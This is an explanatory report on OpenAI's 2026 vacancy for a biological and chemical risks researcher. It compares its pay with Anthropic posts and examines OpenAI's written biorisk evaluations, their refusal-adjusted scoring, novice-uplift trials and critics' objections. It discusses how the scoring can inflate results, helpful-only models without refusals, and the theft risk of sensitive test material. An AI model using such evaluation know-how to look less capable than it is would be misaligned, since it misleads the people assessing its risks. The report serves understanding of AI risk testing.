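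### Tops, middles and bottoms

OpenAI's maximum of $455,000 is 1.86 times Anthropic's minimum of $245,000, which is presumably where "almost double" came from. It is only 1.60 times Anthropic's maximum of $285,000. The lowest salary in any surviving copy of OpenAI's advert is $295,000, 4% more than Anthropic's maximum, so a reporter comparing those two figures could have written that the jobs paid almost the same.

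Anthropic's pay range is well established, since Anthropic's *Policy Manager*, a copy of the advert on another job board, lists the same range as the press reports. OpenAI's range is less certain because two versions survive. An undated copy of its advert on Omega Venture Partners' board lists $310,000 to $460,000. A June 2026 copy on ScoutJobs lists $295,000 to $445,000, and Axios' *Help wanted* gave the same figures in July.

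| OpenAI's range | Bottom, as a multiple of Anthropic's $245,000 | Middle, as a multiple of $265,000 | Top, as a multiple of $285,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $310,000–$460,000 (undated) | 1.27 | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| $295,000–$445,000 (June and July 2026) | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| Up to $455,000 (March 2026 press reports) | unknown | unknown | 1.60 |

The middle is the fairest single comparison for someone who knows nothing about the candidates, and it puts OpenAI 40% to 45% ahead.

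### The missing bottom of the March range

The bottom of OpenAI's range in March is unknown. The news reports gave only the top, and OpenAI has taken down the original advert.

Even the top of the pay range is slightly doubtful, because neither surviving copy of the listing has $455,000. OpenAI may have used that figure briefly, or someone may have miscopied $445,000. A currency conversion could also have introduced a small error. The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, gave the salary as £335,000 with the dollar figure in brackets, and £335,000 is about $455,000 at $1.36 to the pound but about $445,000 at $1.33.

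Judging by OpenAI's other adverts, the March post could have started at $295,000, $310,000 or $380,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025), posted on 31 October, has the range of $310,000 to $460,000, which suggests that the undated copy is from before March. *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) offered $380,000 to $445,000 in New York on 24 February. On 29 April OpenAI advertised a job with the same title in San Francisco at $295,000 to $445,000, so it was evidently changing its ranges that spring.

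If OpenAI's range ended at $455,000, its midpoint would be 1.42, 1.44 or 1.58 times Anthropic's, depending on which of those three starting points is used. Even $455,000 is only 1.72 times Anthropic's midpoint, so the claim that the pay was nearly double would fail whatever the missing figure was.

### Policy jobs and research jobs

Anthropic was hiring a policy manager, while OpenAI was hiring a research engineer. OpenAI also hires policy managers in this field, and it pays them about what Anthropic does. It offered $207,000 to $295,000 for its Model Policy Manager, who writes rules on how models handle chemical and biological requests. For its *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, OpenAI offers $261,000 to $290,000 and asks for at least seven years' experience or equivalent depth. The midpoints of these ranges are $251,000 and $275,500, and Anthropic's is $265,000.

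At OpenAI, the midpoint of the researcher's pay range was a third to a half higher than the midpoints of the policy managers' ranges. The 40% to 45% gap between OpenAI's researcher and Anthropic's policy manager is similar. The difference between research and policy jobs could therefore explain the whole gap, without assuming that OpenAI is the more generous employer.

Anthropic's pay for researchers doing similar testing is harder to compare because the best match is older. Its listing for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, on a team that tests models for extreme risks, was online by June 2025 with a salary of $280,000 to $425,000. OpenAI's two ranges for the biological and chemical post are 5% to 11% higher, depending on the version and the point in the range. Salaries may have risen since Anthropic's listing, so the difference could be smaller still. In 2025,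 OpenAI offered $245,000 to $440,000 for a research engineer for biology and CBRN, and the midpoint was $10,000 below Anthropic's.

Two other Anthropic posts were for scientists. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, which a job board took down in August 2025, offered $315,000 to $340,000, with a higher minimum than OpenAI's post and a much lower maximum. Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026), the closest in date to the March vacancy, was posted on 24 April at $300,000 to $320,000. The midpoint of OpenAI's range is about 20% higher, but OpenAI wanted engineers to build tests, while Anthropic wanted biologists to help build safeguards.

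Comparing maximum salaries for a cybersecurity role would suggest the opposite, that Anthropic pays almost double what OpenAI does. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* role pays $320,000 to $850,000, and the top of that range is 1.87 times the $455,000 that made news at OpenAI. A range that wide probably covers everyone from fairly junior engineers to a few very senior ones, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison based on a maximum alone.

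### The post among OpenAI's other safety jobs

OpenAI offered no extra pay for biology and chemistry. It advertised a general Preparedness researcher job at $310,000 to $460,000, the same range as in the undated copy of the biological and chemical advert. It also offered the later range, $295,000 to $445,000, to researchers working on risk mitigations and, in June 2026, to the cybersecurity risks researcher. The company seems to have had one range for safety researchers, which it revised from time to time.

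OpenAI later raised the pay for some of these jobs. The cybersecurity range rose to $380,000 to $500,000. In May, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* covered a job on self-improvement risks, which then paid $295,000 to $445,000. By October, OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* had the same range as the cybersecurity job. OpenAI had taken down the biological and chemical advert by September, so there is no way to tell whether that salary would have risen too.

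IBTimes UK also made an uneven comparison when it set the $445,000 beside the pay for Anthropic's safety fellowship, which is $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 over a full year. Fellowship pay is a poor guide to what Anthropic pays permanent researchers.

Two leadership posts at OpenAI paid more than the March vacancy. The *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* had an estimated base salary of $460,000, which is $5,000 above the reported top for the researcher. Upstarts Media gave the salary as "$460,000+", so the final offer may have been higher. The *Head of Preparedness* had an estimated base salary of $555,000, 22% above the researcher's reported top. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* also reported that figure.

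The specialists' jobs generally paid less than the researcher's. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* job requires at least eight years of technical CBRN experience and pays $158,400 to $320,000. OpenAI listed a single figure, $325,000, for the threat modeler, a risk analyst on the Preparedness team. The investigator who looks for users seeking biological or chemical weapons is an exception, with maximum pay close to the researcher's. The table orders the posts by the midpoint of their latest pay range.

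| OpenAI post | Base salary | Main background wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | $555,000 | Leadership of the whole programme |
| Research Lead, chemical and biological risk | $460,000 | Machine learning; biosecurity "nice to have" |
| Self-improvement risks researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | Technical research; earlier work on AI safety or machine learning a bonus |
| Cybersecurity risks researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | Machine learning; cybersecurity "nice to have" |
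| Biological and chemical risks researcher | $295,000–$445,000 | Machine learning or another technical field relevant to AI risk |
| Abuse investigator, CBRN | $230,400–$425,000 | Biosecurity, plus technical investigation |
| Threat modeler | $325,000 | Threat modelling and risk analysis |
| Biosecurity policy manager | $261,000–$290,000 | Biology or biosecurity, and policy |
| Model policy manager | $207,000–$295,000 | Chemistry, biology or biosecurity, and policy |
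| Biosafety red-teaming specialist | $158,400–$320,000 | CBRN |

### Salary without the shares

All the OpenAI figures are for base salary, the fixed part of pay. In its fuller adverts, such as the one for the cybersecurity researcher, OpenAI also promises "generous equity" and performance bonuses. Equity is a stake in the company, usually shares or similar units that employees come to own gradually over several years. At a fast-growing company it can be worth more than the salary, but its value can also fall and employees may have to wait to sell. OpenAI does not state the equity's value in the adverts, so the advertised ranges understate what its staff can expect to earn.

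Equity could change the comparison in either direction. The middle salaries are $385,000 at OpenAI, from the undated copy, and $265,000 at Anthropic. If each company added shares worth $200,000 a year, for example, the totals would be $585,000 and $465,000, and OpenAI's lead would shrink from 45% to 26%. If OpenAI instead added $300,000 and Anthropic $100,000, the totals would be $685,000 and $365,000, and OpenAI would be paying almost double. The adverts don't show which example is closer to the truth, but the press claim was about salaries.

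OpenAI reserves the right to change base pay and bases each offer on location, knowledge, skills and experience, so the published salaries don't show what anyone earned. Few new hires are likely to start at the top of the range.

### Machine-learning skill and weapons knowledge

OpenAI pays a premium for machine-learning skill. It offered its Research Lead $460,000 while treating knowledge of biosecurity as optional. The red-teaming specialist needed eight years in the field and could earn at most $320,000, only $25,000 more than the researcher's minimum salary.

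Weapons knowledge can still be well paid. In the same week as the March news reports, OpenAI advertised for a CBRN investigator at up to $425,000, or 93% of the researcher's reported maximum. It wanted at least five years of tracking misuse in biosecurity or the life sciences, or equivalent education, and familiarity with SQL and Python, which investigators use to search and analyse large amounts of data. Candidates had to be US citizens able to hold a security clearance. The investigator's maximum is $105,000 higher than that of the red-teaming specialist, who belongs to the same department, so the difference probably reflects the technical skills, the clearance or seniority. Both posts are open to remote workers, which may explain why their ranges start so low.

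Anthropic's salaries also seem to depend more on the type of job than on the danger involved. In July, Axios found the company recruiting specialists in explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime, all at salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s. An expert in chemical weapons apparently earned about as much as an expert in fraud. Anthropic's research biologists earned somewhat more than its policy manager would have, although both jobs required scientific expertise.

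The most likely reason is competition between employers. An engineer who can build and test language models can also work on products at any AI company, whereas a specialist in chemical weapons defence has mostly had only governments and their contractors to choose from. If so, the $455,000 was roughly what OpenAI would have offered any safety researcher, even one who never worked on chemistry or biology.

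## The tests of whether a model could help a novice

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, twelve days before the BBC reported on the vacancy, gives results from four tests of the kind the new researcher would look after. They bear on the High level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI was still using all four in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. They are written tests, mostly about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and the model takes them alone, without a novice.

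According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI chose this subject because it hypothesizes that learning to work in a laboratory, especially troubleshooting and acquiring tacit knowledge, is one of the main obstacles for novices. Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people pick up by doing experiments and seldom write down. If the hypothesis is right, a model that diagnoses failed experiments as well as an expert could supply some of what a novice lacks.

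### What the four tests contain

SecureBio, the biosecurity group that had tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, supplied the virology test. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so random guessing would succeed about once in 16 times with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Astra's test had 322 questions, though OpenAI had put the number at 350 in March. The 36 expert virologists SecureBio tested scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI sets its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of those experts' scores.

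ProtocolQA Open-Ended is about common published protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments. Each question describes a protocol with a serious mistake and the result of following it, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI adapted 108 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model can't pick the answer from a list. The comparison group was 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, and the threshold is 54%.

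OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy from the GPT-4 study. It has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each, covering all five stages of creating a biological threat. Some should be obscure to anyone outside the field, because finding the answer requires tracking down a paper's authors or knowing the right people. Others should be too hard for anyone who has not tried the procedure. OpenAI has not published the questions, so models should not have seen them in training. It bases the 80% threshold on the experts' most common answer to each question.

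For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI wanted protocols that are not available online. Scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing at least several steps of any that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each procedure, 156 in all, in which someone makes a realistic mistake and the experiment fails. Twelve other scientists with doctorates took the test, and their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, is the threshold.

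The table gives the results. GPT-5.4's figures for tacit knowledge come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. For the other tests, OpenAI's text only compares GPT-5.4's results with those of experts or earlier models.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Above 22.1%, the experts' average | 55.8% | 63.1% |
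| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | Below 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 65%, or 83.8% with refusals counted as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Slightly above earlier models | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds are less exact than they look. The TroubleshootingBench group had only 12 people, so two or three of them decide where the 80th percentile falls. OpenAI has also described two of its figures inconsistently. It called 54% on ProtocolQA a "consensus expert baseline" in March and an 80th-percentile score from July. It called 22.1% on virology the experts' median in March and their mean from July. A researcher responsible for the tests' scientific validity would need to know which descriptions were right.

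### Counting refusals as correct answers

Astra's result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Its raw score was 63.33%, or 38 correct answers out of 60, ten short of the 48 it needed. But Astra declined to answer some questions, or answered them only in part for safety reasons. OpenAI counts these as correct, because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. The refusal-adjusted score is 90%, or 54 out of 60, so 16 questions must have changed from wrong to right. Astra answered the other six incorrectly.

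The two scores, 38 and 54, are the lowest and highest Astra could have got if it had answered every question. To reach the threshold, it would have had to get at least ten of the 16 withheld answers right. Guessing would have produced about four right answers, for a total of 42, or 70%.

SecureBio instead corrects for refusals by leaving out the refused questions. Astra got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. GPT-5.4's two scores imply that it refused about 11 questions, and leaving those out puts it closer to the threshold, at almost exactly 80%.

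Both corrections can distort the score. Leaving out refused questions assumes that a model would do as well on them as on the ones it answers, but it probably refuses the most sensitive questions, which may also be the hardest. The problem is worst when refusals are common, and SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its test sets. OpenAI's method is more cautious, but it gives a higher score to a model that refuses more, so a model that refused every question would get 100%.

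This makes refusal-adjusted scores a poor guide to progress. Astra's raw score on tacit knowledge was slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, yet its adjusted score was six points higher. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's results mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. Running the test on a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse, would remove most of the uncertainty. OpenAI already reports results from such a version for its expert-level tests.

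### Why Astra is High after missing a threshold

With refusals counted as correct, Astra scores above the threshold on three tests and below it on ProtocolQA. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as High. Missing one indicative threshold does not rule out High capability, especially as OpenAI treats all its scores as lower bounds.

ProtocolQA is also hard to pass. If 54% is the 80th-percentile score among the 19 scientists, a model could do better than most of them and still fall short. A novice might get useful help from an adviser only as good as the average scientist, so missing the threshold is weak evidence that Astra could not help.

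In March, OpenAI used a different rule for cybersecurity. It wrote that excelling on all three of its cyber tests was necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to be High. GPT-5.4 met all three thresholds, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability. Under the same rule, Astra's ProtocolQA result would have kept it below High in biology. OpenAI was more cautious in biology, which is reasonable if it thinks the tests are incomplete or the possible harm is greater. But it has not said how many of the four biological scores would have to fall below their thresholds before it stopped treating a model as High.

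### Tests that may be saturated

OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests that Astra passed, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench. It first raised doubts about them in July, when it released the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The best adjusted score on tacit knowledge was Terra's 84.1%, and the best on TroubleshootingBench was Sol's 48.0%. Both were lower than the scores of GPT-5.5, the previous model. OpenAI thought the tests might be saturated and the small declines might be noise.

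The tacit-knowledge test has only 60 questions, so a score of 84% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and the test cannot reliably distinguish a model that scores 84% from one that scores 90%. In April, OpenAI had also reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% with no adjustment for refusals.

TroubleshootingBench is a stranger case, because the models were still getting about half the questions wrong. A test can have a ceiling well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or if the markers expect an answer that a competent scientist might not give. Or the models may have stopped improving at this kind of problem. OpenAI could find out by asking more experts to attempt the questions that every model gets wrong. If the experts agreed on the answers, the test would still have room to measure progress.

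There is some outside evidence that progress had slowed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.5. It found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security over the helpful-only version of GPT-5, although it was studying help for experts. In SecureBio's tests, Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on the virology test, 57.8%, but it only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and scored six points lower than Sol on a broader biology test.

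If OpenAI retires both tests, the two left will be the virology test, which Astra passes, and ProtocolQA, which it fails. The High classification would then depend even more on OpenAI's judgement, unless new tests replaced the old ones.

### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

None of the four tests is designed to measure skill in making chemical weapons, although the vacancy's title named both biological and chemical risks. OpenAI uses the biological results "as indicators" to classify models for its whole "Biological and Chemical" category, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe.

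Severity is a good basis for deciding which tests to build first. A contagious disease can spread far beyond where it is released, while a chemical agent mostly harms people nearby. OpenAI's framework covers harm to thousands of people, and the worst biological attacks could harm far more. But expected harm also depends on how likely an attack is. If chemical attacks were easier to carry out, they could deserve attention even though each one would probably kill fewer people.

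Severity also doesn't affect whether a biology score predicts skill in chemistry. The score would predict it only if models that are better at biology also tend to be better at chemistry. That may well be true to some extent, since new models tend to improve in many subjects at once and careful troubleshooting is useful in any laboratory. But OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and Astra contain no evidence of how closely the two abilities are related. Making a chemical compound requires different knowledge from growing cells or viruses, and a model could be much better at one than the other.

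The closest thing to a chemical test came in April, with GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran a check of general biochemistry that included predicting the products of chemical reactions and working out the steps by which organic molecules react. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, up from 30.97% for GPT-5.4. The increase was smaller than the 30% jump that OpenAI had decided beforehand would call for further investigation, so OpenAI took no further action. The check combined chemistry with questions about proteins and DNA in a single score, so a large improvement in chemistry alone might not have shown up. OpenAI described the skills as correlated with biological risk and did not present the check as a measure of chemical risk. Its July and September system cards do not list the check among their biological and chemical tests.

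For now, the gap has little effect on the High classification. The label covers both biology and chemistry, so OpenAI has to protect against chemical misuse whenever it treats a model as High in biology, regardless of the model's skill in chemistry. The gap would matter more if biological scores fell and OpenAI wanted to remove the label. It also matters at the Critical level. OpenAI's expert-level tests concern proteins, DNA and viruses, so a model might do poorly on all of them even if it could help an expert design a dangerous new chemical. Even at High, chemical tests would help OpenAI decide which requests its safeguards most need to catch.

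### From written answers to laboratory work

A model that passes these tests can answer difficult questions about experiments, but it is harder to establish whether it could get a novice through them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, examined how companies were testing for this danger. They found that public benchmarks were common but quickly became saturated, and that their implications for real biological risk were uncertain. They thought SecureBio's virology test was more informative than the other main benchmarks because it targets tacit knowledge. But even a good written test leaves out what they call "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill that comes from practice, such as handling samples without contaminating them.

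Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests did not fully resolve the doubts of the people most sceptical of the risk. A sceptic can accept that a model knows more virology than most virologists and still doubt that an amateur could use that knowledge. But the tests do not rule out the risk either, and Ho and Berg thought Anthropic had largely been justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

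SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* responds to criticism of this kind. It agrees that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence, but argues that written tests are still useful and rank above purely theoretical arguments. That seems right as long as a company uses the tests to decide which models need closer study. The argument is weaker when the tests are most of the evidence for a release decision.

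Two studies from February 2026 provide a rough check on how informative the written scores are. Both gave novices leading models from mid-2025, but one had them work on problems on a computer and the other had them work in a laboratory.

The computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores rose most, about fourfold, on a test about human pathogens. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues.

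The effect was large, but the study was small and tested its two groups differently. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written problems, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and most did a single task. Everyone knew whether they had AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, so people were not making full use of the models.

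The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a much larger randomised trial run for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and half of them studying biological subjects. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people), with the companies' automatic safety filters off. Participants had safety training but no instruction in the experiments, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use.

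The study had five tasks, based on the steps of making a harmless virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of them more people completed the step with AI than with the internet alone.

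Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a figure below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so the rate with AI would be about 9%, with a range of roughly 5% to 15%.

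The trial was too small to narrow the range because so few people finished. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% by the usual standard of significance. Earlier laboratory trials were smaller, with ten participants or fewer. Anthropic had run planning trials of about that size for Claude Opus 4, with a fivefold improvement as one of its warning levels. Ho and Berg objected that it was unclear where Anthropic's thresholds came from. A multiplier is also hard to interpret without a starting point, since rises from 1% to 5% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

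The laboratory trial left out obstacles an attacker would face, such as obtaining a laboratory and materials and avoiding attention. Participants also had only eight weeks, while an attacker could take longer or work in a group. Some of the participants' difficulty came from using the models. The models gave them good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on another task often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and the AI group found the models less helpful by the end than in the second week.

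The studies show that models helped novices much more with written problems than with laboratory work. Models of about the same age made novices four times as accurate on computer-based problems, but probably gave them less than a threefold advantage in the laboratory and perhaps none. The tasks and participants differed, so the ratio between these results can't be used to convert one kind of score into the other. Still, a company that inferred laboratory success directly from test scores in 2025 would very likely have overestimated it.

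OpenAI may still be right to classify Astra as High. The trial began in June 2025, before OpenAI had released any model it treated as High, and Astra came out more than a year later. Newer models may be better at getting useful details from an inexperienced user, and machines may take over some of the physical work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents outperformed the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks, and that a laboratory robot could successfully carry out one model's instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra.

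Such studies are slow, however. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session and 15 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. OpenAI could not run such a trial for every release. But laboratory trials could make its written tests more useful if researchers gave novices the models it had tested and checked which test scores best predicted who succeeded.

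## The objections raised in March 2026 and the answers to them

Most of the critics who spoke up after the adverts in March 2026 questioned whether AI companies should do this work at all, and few discussed how well the tests predict what a novice could do. In the BBC's report of 17 March, the technology researcher Stephanie Hare asked whether it was ever safe to let AI systems handle sensitive information about chemicals, explosives and radiological weapons. She added that no treaty or regulation covered the work. Other critics objected that the companies were judging their own products, or that talk of catastrophe exaggerated the danger and made good publicity.

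Hare's safety concern applies more to the material testers keep than to the tests themselves. The claim about regulation was too broad, since some laws already applied. The complaint about self-assessment is the hardest to answer.

### Giving weapons information to AI

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, turned Hare's question into an argument. It reasoned that a company has to give a model weapons-related information to test it, and that the knowledge then remains in the company's training data, tests and staff expertise. Semafor had encouraged a similar reading by reporting that Anthropic's new expert would help "train" Claude.

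Testing a model does not normally teach it anything. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A finished model uses those numbers to answer questions but does not change them, so a chatbot learns nothing about wheels from answering the 200 questions in the bicycle-wheel test. The company could add the questions to the training data for its next model, but that would ruin the test, so the researcher responsible for it has a good reason to keep them out.

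Any dangerous knowledge that a test reveals was already in the model, and an attacker might have found it anyway. If OpenAI did not test, the danger would remain and the company would not know about it.

There are exceptions. In August 2025, before it let the public download its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology. It wanted to know what an attacker could achieve by doing the same, since it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The testers did make a model more dangerous in that experiment, but they kept it inside the company.

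Even ordinary testing produces material that could be dangerous if stolen. A set of questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon, with experts' answers, could help an attacker who never used an AI model. Testers can reduce this danger by asking about harmless substitutes. The private biology tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) cover either work that leads directly to harmful agents or work on deliberate substitutes for them. Substitutes are safer to store, but a good score on them is weaker evidence that a model can do the real task.

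Filters raise a similar problem, because their makers need examples of the conversations the filter should catch. When Anthropic built its nuclear filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency could not share some of what it knew, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test cases, so neither had to share protected information.

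Heidy Khlaaf made almost the opposite complaint about that filter. Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. According to the institute, Khlaaf called the filter "security theater", arguing that a model is only as good as its training data and that a filter is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good argument about nuclear weapons, because governments keep much of the essential knowledge classified, but it is weaker for biology, where researchers publish a great deal and a model could help someone find, combine and apply it.

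A helpful-only model is perhaps the most sensitive thing to protect, because it has no trained refusals for a thief to get round. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes encrypting the weights of unreleased models, requiring more than one person to approve access, and keeping detailed logs. Only authorised staff can use such models, and OpenAI limits how fast they can send requests. These are sensible precautions, but the published description is too general for outsiders to judge how well they would withstand a determined thief, so Hare's complaint that the work happens "out of sight" is fair here.

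### Treaties that bind governments

The two main treaties on these weapons are broad, and neither deals with testing AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governments promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons. They also promise never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *CWC Treaty*). The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons.

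Both treaties bind governments, which must pass laws that apply to people and companies. Both also permit protective work. They allow a researcher to write questions that test whether a chatbot would help a poisoner, because doing so is not developing a weapon. But they set no rules for how the researcher should store the questions, who may see them or who should check the results. Neither treaty covers dirty bombs, which Hare mentioned, although a 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires governments to make it a crime to build a radioactive device with intent to harm.

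Silicon Canals went further than Hare and wrote that international institutions had yet to seriously discuss how the chemical treaty applies to language models. That claim was already out of date. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, had set up a working group on AI and released its report on 11 March, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*. The BBC's story came six days later.

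The working group concluded in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people could use language models, tools for planning chemical synthesis and automated laboratories in ways that undermine the treaty, either deliberately or through ignorance and too much trust in a machine's answers. It was particularly interested in remotely operated automated laboratories, because they reduce the need for practical skill and could make the usual signs of a weapons programme harder to spot. It recommended that the OPCW monitor the technology, build up its own expertise, work more closely with outside bodies, and develop indicators of AI misuse to share with member governments. These recommendations put no duties on AI companies.

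The biological treaty is further behind because it has no inspectors. Its members spent 2025 trying to agree on ways to strengthen it, but procedural deadlock stopped them from adopting a final report, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They met again in August 2026, in the second-to-last session before a 2027 review conference, according to NTI. Even if members agree on inspections at that conference, the inspectors would presumably visit laboratories and factories rather than AI companies.

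### Laws that bind companies

Regional laws come much closer to covering the work in the vacancy. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) had been in force since 1 January 2026 when the BBC ran its story. The European Union's AI Act rules for the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, although the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

| Rules | In force | What they require on CBRN risk |
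|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and follow it. They must publish a summary of their assessments with each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies that sign the voluntary code agree to treat CBRN as one of these, test for it, and send reports to the Commission |
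| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with 72 hours to report serious incidents |

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in late May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Following California's law, the framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The definition includes harm from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it. A stolen helpful-only model could therefore come under the framework even though OpenAI never meant to release it.

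The lower bar may change less than it seems to, because OpenAI's tiers for CBRN capability repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word and still include no nuclear or radiological level.

In the new framework, OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, to reassess the framework at least once a year, and to publish the reasons for important changes within 30 days. These promises are harder to abandon quietly than the voluntary ones of 2023. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and the EU can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

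Hare was therefore wrong if "regulation" means any legal duty to assess and report these risks. The export rules behind OpenAI's restriction to US persons also cover some of the information itself. But no law specifies how a company must run a chemical or biological test, what score is too high, or what security a set of dangerous questions needs. California mostly requires a company to publish its own method and follow it.

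The United States has no federal equivalent. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in early June, proposed one that would build on the state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that helped test GPT-5.5. In the same week, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and two members of Congress circulated a draft bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment*, written after Axios's report in July, noted that Congress had tried and failed for years to pass a comprehensive AI safety law.

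### Companies marking their own work

The Next Web objected that the companies building the most dangerous capabilities were also deciding how to contain them. OpenAI chooses most of its biological tests, sets the warning scores and decides what the results mean, and it earns money when it releases the model. In March the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* added that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had robust commitments not to release models they judged highly dangerous. OpenAI has a rule against releasing a Critical model without adequate safeguards, but it decides what is adequate and can rewrite the rule.

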